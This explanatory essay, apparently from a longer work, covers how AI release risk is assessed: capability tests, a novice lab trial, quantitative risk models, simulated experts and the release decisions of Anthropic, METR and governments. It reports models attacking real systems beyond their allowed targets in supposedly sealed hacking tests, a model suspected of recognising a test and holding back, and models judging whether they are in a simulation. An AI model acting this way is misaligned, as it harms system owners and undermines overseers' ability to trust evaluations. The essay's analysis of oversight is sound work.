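A test may accurately measure something other than what the decision depends on. Developers want to know whether their models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. One common test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 350 questions about laboratory work with viruses. According to OpenAI, specialists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the questions, each of which presents a laboratory problem and four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess on a question with six statements would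 be right about once in 64 tries. In 2025, leading models outscored expert virologists on this test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The two results are compatible because the written test measures what a model knows, while the trial measured what a beginner can do with its help. A beginner must also describe the problem correctly, notice when something has gone wrong and have steady enough hands to follow the advice. OpenAI suspects that tacit knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices, and notes that laboratory studies may change the conclusions it draws from written tests. Any risk calculation that starts from a written score has to account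 for how much of the model's knowledge a beginner can put to use.

The trial doesn't prove that the models gave no help. A trial of 153 people, half of them with AI, would probably miss the effect even if AI raised the share of novices who finished from 10% to 20%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Tests of the newer models have mostly measured other things. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable on its biology tests, with a mix of gains and losses compared with earlier models and no sudden jump. Mowshowitz says that Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements in the same model. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra detected it was being tested and held back on some tasks. Either that or differences between the tests would explain the conflicting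 results.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tested people working with AI, but with specialists instead of novices. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 32 participants in two research exercises, 27 said that without Claude Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to have saved the specialists a lot of time, but the graders didn't expect the resulting plans to work. These results don't show whether a novice with a late-2026 model would do better in the lab than the novices in the trial.

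A test's findings can also go out of date because somebody acts on them. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer safety filters switched off and found that it rarely refused one type of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. With the filters on, all versions had refused every such request. The warning was useful, but nobody can check it against the released model, just as nobody could check Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths after Britain changed its policy.

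### Security tests that were not sealed

Testers usually measure how well a model can hack by building a target and isolating it from the outside world. In 2026, several developers found that security tests they had assumed to be isolated were connected to real systems, and that their models had broken into some of those systems. Isolation was an assumption of the tests, just as uncracked rock was an assumption of the seepage model, and the AI models' scores could not show that it was false.

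Breaking into a server may be the assigned task in a sealed test, but on the open internet it is an attack on somebody's property. A model that mistakes the real world for a test can therefore do real damage. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes that in some of these incidents the models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their task.

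Testers have since built new tests around these incidents. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score did not carry over when the institute tested much the same behaviour in a different simulation, where someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network, so the test could not harm anyone. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

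The 12% is hard to interpret too. The institute found that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. OpenAI reports that if Astra attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But models had already mistaken real systems for simulated ones, so the institute is running further experiments.

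Testers can much more easily check whether the test environment is sealed off. Before a test begins, an engineer can try to reach the outside world from inside the environment, and can try again after any change to the equipment. OpenAI has isolated its tests more strictly since its own incident, and it now monitors every run in which an Astra model uses tools. If the monitor raises an alarm, it pages a person who can stop the run.

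## Can the harm from releasing an AI model be calculated?

Suppose an AI model solves 60% of the problems in a hacking test. Its developer still doesn't know how many firms criminals would rob with the model's help, or how much those firms would lose. Without these figures, nobody can apply the cost-loss rule to a release. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that a capability score is an input to a calculation of risk, not its result. A risk model is that calculation, and it links a capability to the probability and size of harm through a chain of steps.

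### From a test score to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. The modellers begin with a scenario that specifies who attacks whom and how. For cybercrime, their categories gave 560 combinations, from which they chose nine to model. They then break the attack into steps that must all succeed. They also include the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the damage from each successful attempt.

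Next they use crime statistics, case studies and reports by security firms to estimate all these numbers for a world without useful AI. A specialist reviews the estimates. In one check, the modellers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave a reviewer, and he objected to all three.

To estimate how AI changes an attacker's chance of success, researchers rank the tasks in a hacking test by difficulty. For each of several tasks, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step of an attack if using an AI model for which that task was the hardest it could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.

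The last step is to combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain number, with a higher chance of drawing values the experts thought more likely, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the spread of results.

### An invented example

Imagine that criminal groups are holding small firms to ransom. All the figures below are made up.

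| | Without AI | With the new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of getting into the firm's network | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of then reaching important files | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the firm then pays | 40% | 40% |
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 80 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Damage a year | $1 million | $8 million |

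AI has doubled three of the numbers, so the damage is eight times as high. But the experts aren't sure of the three percentages in the right-hand column. Suppose they think each is equally likely to be half their best guess, exactly their best guess, or double it. In one run the computer might draw 20%, 20% and 80%, which gives $32 million. In the next it might draw 5%, 10% and 40%, which gives $2 million.

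| Steps with an uncertain probability | Range of annual damage |
|---|---|
| None | $8 million |
| One | $4 million to $16 million |
| Two | $2 million to $32 million |
| All three | $1 million to $64 million |

Each uncertain step multiplies the ratio between the top and bottom of the range by four. The extremes are rare because all three draws have to go the same way. About 70% of runs give between $4 million and $16 million, and about 15% give $32 million or more. The average is $12.7 million, well above the $8 million from multiplying the best guesses, because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away.

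These results assume that the three errors are independent. If the experts have misjudged AI in general, they have probably misjudged every step in the same direction. If the three percentages always rise and fall together, the damage is $1 million, $8 million or $64 million, each with a one-in-three chance, and the average rises to $24.3 million. The chance of the worst result rises from 4% to 33%, even though the experts' estimates haven't changed.

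SaferAI's modellers partly allow for this by taking all the numbers in one run from the same expert, so that a generally pessimistic expert stays pessimistic throughout. Otherwise they treat the numbers as independent. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers calls independence a limiting assumption, and explains that modelling the links would require experts to estimate more numbers. With ten factors, there are 45 pairs that might be linked.

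### Thresholds and Bayesian networks

Sometimes a developer or regulator only needs to know whether the risk exceeds a set limit, not how much damage to expect each year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show where one fact changes the probability of another. The paper's main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The nodes include how convincing AI-written messages are, how easily criminals can get the AI, and how well filters work.

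A network is easy to update. In another invented example, analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model greatly helps phishing gangs. If it does, the chance that losses become intolerable is 40%, and if it doesn't, 5%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. Then banks report a jump in fraud. Such a jump had a 60% chance of happening if the AI model helps gangs and 20% if it doesn't. The chance that it helps rises to

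(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%

and the chance of intolerable losses rises to about 25%. If the developer had promised to restrict the model at 20%, it would now have to act.

The two approaches overlap. Jackson and colleagues write that Monte Carlo simulations typically need established historical data, but SaferAI runs its simulations largely on experts' estimates and arranges the steps as a Bayesian network. The approaches differ mainly in purpose. SaferAI's scenarios follow an attack step by step, so they suit a developer who wants to know which safeguard would prevent the most damage, while a threshold network suits someone who has to monitor many kinds of evidence and decide when to act. But a node in such a network that depends on ten yes-or-no facts may need 1,024 separate probabilities, and an ordinary network can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep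 reacting to each other. Neither method can determine how much harm is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

### Experts, real and simulated

Almost every number about AI in these calculations is somebody's judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransom attacks on small and medium-sized firms, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the modellers did not ask the experts for estimates on the other eight scenarios.

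For those eight, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity specialists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also explores simulated experts, points out that they are cheap, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and able to supply thousands of estimates.

In the ransom scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Such errors multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be about 37 times too low. In the study, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was in some cases over ten times the simulated experts'.

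The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model played all of them. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could do harder tasks, which is inconsistent if that model can also do all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges they gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for a world without AI. In the invented example, replacing the lopsided ranges with very narrow ones around the same best guesses would cut the average damage from $12.7 million to about $8 million, even with no change of opinion about AI.

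The humans weren't always consistent either. One apparently ignored the figure for attackers without AI and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Some widened their ranges when they were far from the group's average, which seems sensible, but others hardly did. SaferAI gave all nine equal weight, whereas Cooke's method would have tested them first.

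A workshop of 22 specialists later discussed both approaches. Its report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), was written by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, several of whom had built the methods under discussion. The report records concern about simulated experts. Nobody has shown that their estimates are accurate rather than just plausible. Agreement with humans proves little when groups of human experts disagree among themselves. The approach is also circular, because the tool that estimates the danger belongs to the same family of systems as the thing it is assessing. A more capable language model might recognise that it was helping to judge AI and skew its answers. The paper recommends combining simulated experts with human oversight.

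A risk model of this kind is structured expert judgement. It may well improve on the experts' quick guesses, because they consider each step separately and a computer does the multiplication. But it can't independently check the estimates it is built on. If a developer's security team estimates every step and the result supports the team's view that a release is safe, the developer still has only one source of evidence. Simulated experts are hardly more independent, because a language model learned what it knows about cybercrime largely from what human experts wrote.

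### How well have experts judged AI?

This dependence on experts would matter less if they were reliable judges of AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists skilled at forecasting for the yearly probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the results.

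The typical expert answered 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study. That rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that, on the same test, o3 scored 43.8% and individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The first AI model to beat the median virologist had already come out in February 2024, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The respondents were therefore wrong by years about something that anyone with access to the test could have measured that day. Their 0.3% estimate was also partly out of date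 when they gave it, but that doesn't mean they should have said 1.5%, since that figure assumed other abilities too.

The experts then made the opposite mistake about what AI could do for beginners. Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, the institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

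| Share of novices who finish all three core tasks | With the internet only | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The forecasters who knew most about viruses were the least accurate, though the groups were small. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

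This second mistake is more worrying for risk models. SaferAI's method takes the AI model's test score as given, so an expert's error about when AI will reach that score doesn't affect the calculation. But the method relies on experts to judge how much an AI model with that score would help an attacker, and these forecasters got a very similar question wrong. The trial also shows how to improve such judgements. After the participants learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

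Forecasts of AI test scores have a mixed record. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best AI model scored 40.7%. For Cybench, one of the two hacking tests in SaferAI's risk models, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

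On Cybench, extending the trend would have given a worse forecast than asking the experts. Murray and colleagues give scores of 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A straight line through those points reaches 28% in December 2025. A line from February's score to the 55% that AI had reached by October gives about 64% for December, which is still too low because progress was speeding up. This is one test with only a few points, and a different curve might have fitted better, but someone would have had to choose it. There was no trend to extend for the effect on novices in a laboratory, because there had been only one trial.

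### What the calculation is good for

SaferAI's modellers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but publish them so that other experts can see where they disagree. If one security specialist calls a release "fairly risky" and another calls it "quite safe", they can both fill in the table for the ransom gangs. They may find that they disagree only about the chance of getting into a network. The developer can then pay for a trial of that step. If the trial settled the figure at 10%, the range in the example would shrink from $1–64 million to $2–32 million. Working out which inputs most affect the result, known as sensitivity analysis, can be useful even when the total is unreliable. Two risk models may also give different estimates of the damage but show that the same safeguard would prevent most of it.

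The nuclear industry went through a similar stage. When American regulators began the first big study of reactor accidents, an adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the 1975 report, and the regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that the report was still useful because it let reviewers challenge particular data and assumptions. However, nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for AI models because they have so many uses.

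A scenario the modellers left out can matter more than all the uncertainty in the ones they included. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI model in the example also enables some unforeseen attack that costs $1 billion a year. That adds $50 million to the expected damage, about four times the $12.7 million from the ransom gangs. This calculation uses the flawed-model formula, with the missing scenario as the flaw. Participants in the workshop thought that many current risk models may give only a lower limit on the risk. Such a limit can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a release is safe. SaferAI's estimates may also overstate the risk, because they leave out most of what defenders would do in response. Adding more steps to a model doesn't necessarily help, because the extra detail may rest on guesses, as it did in the smallpox simulation of Portland.

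The biggest difficulty is that nobody can score an estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, as forecasters can score their predictions after every hurricane. Researchers can still test some of the steps in such an estimate. Much as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the laboratory trial, Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with a hacking task. One of their risk models also predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransom attack once AI can do every task in BountyBench, the other hacking test. Security companies ought to notice such a rise, but they would find it harder to tell how much of it was due to AI, because criminals, their targets and the AI models are all changing at once.

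## How have tests and judgement been combined in AI release decisions?

Developers release new AI models every few months, and each release needs approval even though no risk model can yet show that it is safe. The company that built the AI model usually gives that approval, following a policy it wrote itself.

Most of these policies consist of promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place, and we will delay if we don't". Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls X a tripwire, while developers usually call it a capability threshold. One example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind but had explained little about how they chose the thresholds.

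### Who decides, and under what rules

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a report on its risks every three to six months and keeps a roadmap of planned safety work. Top executives, the board and a trust that helps choose the board can each veto a big advance in capability. But Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The new version also dropped a promise to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance of safety, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, lists this among its criticisms.

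In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must test their most advanced models, and must also model and estimate the large-scale risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of such models, so developers largely choose their own methods.

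Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026). Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the security tests in which their models broke into real systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law.

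The United States has no licensing law for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, because the government has also intervened in releases. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic withdraw two models.

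### Claude Opus 4: a danger the tests couldn't rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. Its policy at the time required them if a model had reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below that threshold. The burden was therefore to prove safety, as it was supposed to be at NASA before the *Columbia* accident.

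The tests showed that Opus 4 clearly did better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold. They didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed it. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer rule out the need for the stricter standard. Because the result was worrying but inconclusive, people had to decide how to respond, and they chose to act as if the threshold had been crossed.

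The precaution had fairly small drawbacks, which made that choice easier. According to Anthropic's announcement, separate programs called classifiers would read requests and replies and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They would need a moderate amount of extra computing and would sometimes block a legitimate question by mistake. More than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems, would make the model harder to steal. If a model's files came to 2,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them and would probably be noticed. Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and said it might relax the safeguards if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

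Critics objected more to the wording than to the safeguards. A post on the EA Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing what it had promised to do before releasing a model at this level. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had never said the model was at that level. A provisional label lets a company act early, but it can also let the company avoid duties that a definite finding would bring.

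Tests are still needed when a safeguard is in place, because the safeguard may fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### When the tests run out

The tests run on Opus 4 could at least distinguish it from Sonnet 3.7. A test stops being useful once every new model passes it, a problem developers call saturation.

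Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If harmless models pass only 20% of the time, a failure is very reassuring. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14%

A year later, harmless models have improved and pass 95% of the time. When the next model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 10% to 10.4%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

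By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic's tests of whether its models could speed up AI research were all close to saturation. The company also asked the staff who used the model most how much it sped up their work, and reported a median answer of a factor of two and a mean of over three. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, objected that this evidence did very little to rule out a dramatic acceleration, though he suspected that the staff's estimates were too high.

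For its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument and found it inadequate. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

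A small survey can easily miss a problem. If a tenth of a company's researchers had seen the model do something alarming, a survey of 15 researchers would have about a one-in-five chance of including none of those who had.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports, since the release, of the model automating any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Giving these reasons made the review more useful, because a reader who learned only that METR accepted the conclusion would have thought better of the survey than METR did.

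The August 2026 report again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic has since begun to measure the share of its research that AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. The share had been below 1% in February. This measure is better evidence than asking staff how productive they feel, because someone can check it task by task. But a model could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up progress much if the remaining tasks were the bottlenecks.

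### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November 2026 the company announced, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the determination was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

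METR had just finished investigating the same question. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave it internal test scores, training data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. The estimates vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 times |
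| METR, from test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher, from the same test scores | About 1.4 times |

Ord objects, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that one unusually large training run may have caused a single jump that looks like a faster trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were just the public part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, staff also put the gain in their own productivity at about 12 times. METR treated that as very loose evidence, and staff productivity is different from the pace of AI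 progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the result.

We can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic was above or below 2. METR's team was not unanimous either. Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

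The public version of the August report was accurate but misleading. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public read only that the factor was less than two. METR told reporters that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

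Acting on an expectation makes sense for a threshold like this one. If better security takes nine months to build, and a company starts only after it has observed progress at double speed, it will make as much progress as it used to make in 18 months before the security is ready. TEPCO had a similar problem when it waited for a review of the tsunami estimate without any temporary defences.

But outsiders can't check an expectation unless the company publishes it, and a threshold is only useful if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic's policy links this threshold to plans for stronger security and closer monitoring of AI inside the company. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

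### Mythos 5.2 and the next biological threshold

In the same month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below a higher threshold, for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for help with known weapons. The exercises with specialists had given mixed evidence, since the model saved time but the graders doubted the plans, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

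Steady improvement on the parts of a task can produce a sudden jump in success on the whole. Suppose a plan works only if all ten of its parts are right, and a model gets each part right 70% of the time. The whole plan works 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. At 80% per part, it works 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. A tester who looked only at finished plans would see almost no successes until the model was close to being dangerous. Scoring the parts separately would give an earlier warning, although the tester would have to know which parts mattered.

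Anthropic supplemented its judgement with limits on access. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted for work on cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic's other new release, Claude Fable 5.2, is a variant of the same underlying model.

### A withdrawal without published reasons

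In the fifth case, a government overrode the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the legal steps. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (2026).

Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a test had gone badly, whether officials were relying on their own judgement, or what changed in the 19 days before the models came back. The withdrawal may have been a false alarm or a sensible response to a serious danger, but either way nobody else can learn from it which results should stop a release. The harbour captain in the earlier example had to name a new fact before he could override the flood model. Similarly, a government could state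 which type of capability worried it and what the developer had to show before the models could return, without publishing anything dangerous.

### May a good result clear a release?

A cautious organisation might let a bad test result stop a release but require more than a good one to approve it. One reason is that failures are easier to prove than safety, as the rule of three showed. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

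A good result is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. In the saturation example, failing the test cut the chance of danger from 10% to 0.14%. If a dangerous model would deliberately fail 30% of the time, the same result would cut it only to 4%, which might still be far above the cost-loss rule's threshold for a catastrophe.

However, the rule is too strict if read literally. A child who can't add two numbers doesn't need an algebra test. Similarly, a model that fails a task much easier than building a weapon, without underperforming on purpose, probably can't help anyone build one. Karnofsky notes that most tests in 2024 were of this kind, and they were a reasonable basis for releasing the models of the time. He proposed pairing each threshold with the hardest test that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult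 as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, but developers need something close to them once their models pass the easy ones.

False alarms are a problem for the other half of the rule. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a safe model and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so most safe models will be held back. Counting a result only if it appears again in a second run lowers that chance to about 5%, but a test that catches a dangerous model 80% of the time would then catch it only 64% of the time. A developer should therefore first investigate a bad result and add temporary protections, and block the release long term only if it can't explain the result or make the release safe. With Opus 4, for example, Anthropic added safeguards and didn't have to cancel the release.

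Delaying a release also costs money. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month. A month's delay that cost a tenth of that, or $370 million, would still be worthwhile if it removed a 1% chance of a loss of more than $37 billion. But the company bears most of the cost of waiting, while other people would bear most of the harm. Its customers also lose whatever good the model would have done.

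A developer may also argue that delay achieves little if a rival sells an equally capable model. That can be true of a single release, but if every developer makes the same argument, none will delay. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down but won't do so alone.

The hardest objection is that when a good test result can't clear a release, the decision often rests on the opinion of people who work for the developer. They choose the tests, interpret the results and may own shares in the company. Replacing a saturated test with a staff survey technically follows the rule but adds little independent evidence. The second piece of evidence should come from someone outside the developer, or should still hold if the test is wrong. NASA had the latter kind for Artemis II when its engineers tested the structure beneath the heat shield.

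### Outside evaluators, staged release and scored predictions

Outside evaluators can provide some of that independence. METR reported things that Anthropic's public report had left out. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

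The developer still controls much of what outsiders may see and publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

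Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from rivals, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets. An evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill can't fully replace such a regulator.

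Staged release limits the damage if the tests are wrong. A developer first gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. The early stages are good at revealing accidents, such as an agent that deletes files. They reveal much less about criminal uses, such as ransom attacks, because the first users are vetted organisations like hospitals and security firms, which are the least likely to misuse the model.

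Published predictions would help test the people making the judgements. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. His forecast was specific enough for others to see how far off it was, unlike a judgement of "low risk". A developer could publish similar forecasts with each release, such as how often its classifiers will miss a planted request, what an outside tester will find or how fast its models will improve over the next six months. Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 already depends on a forecast of that last kind. If the company published the figure and the date by which it expects to reach it, METR could compare them with what happened.
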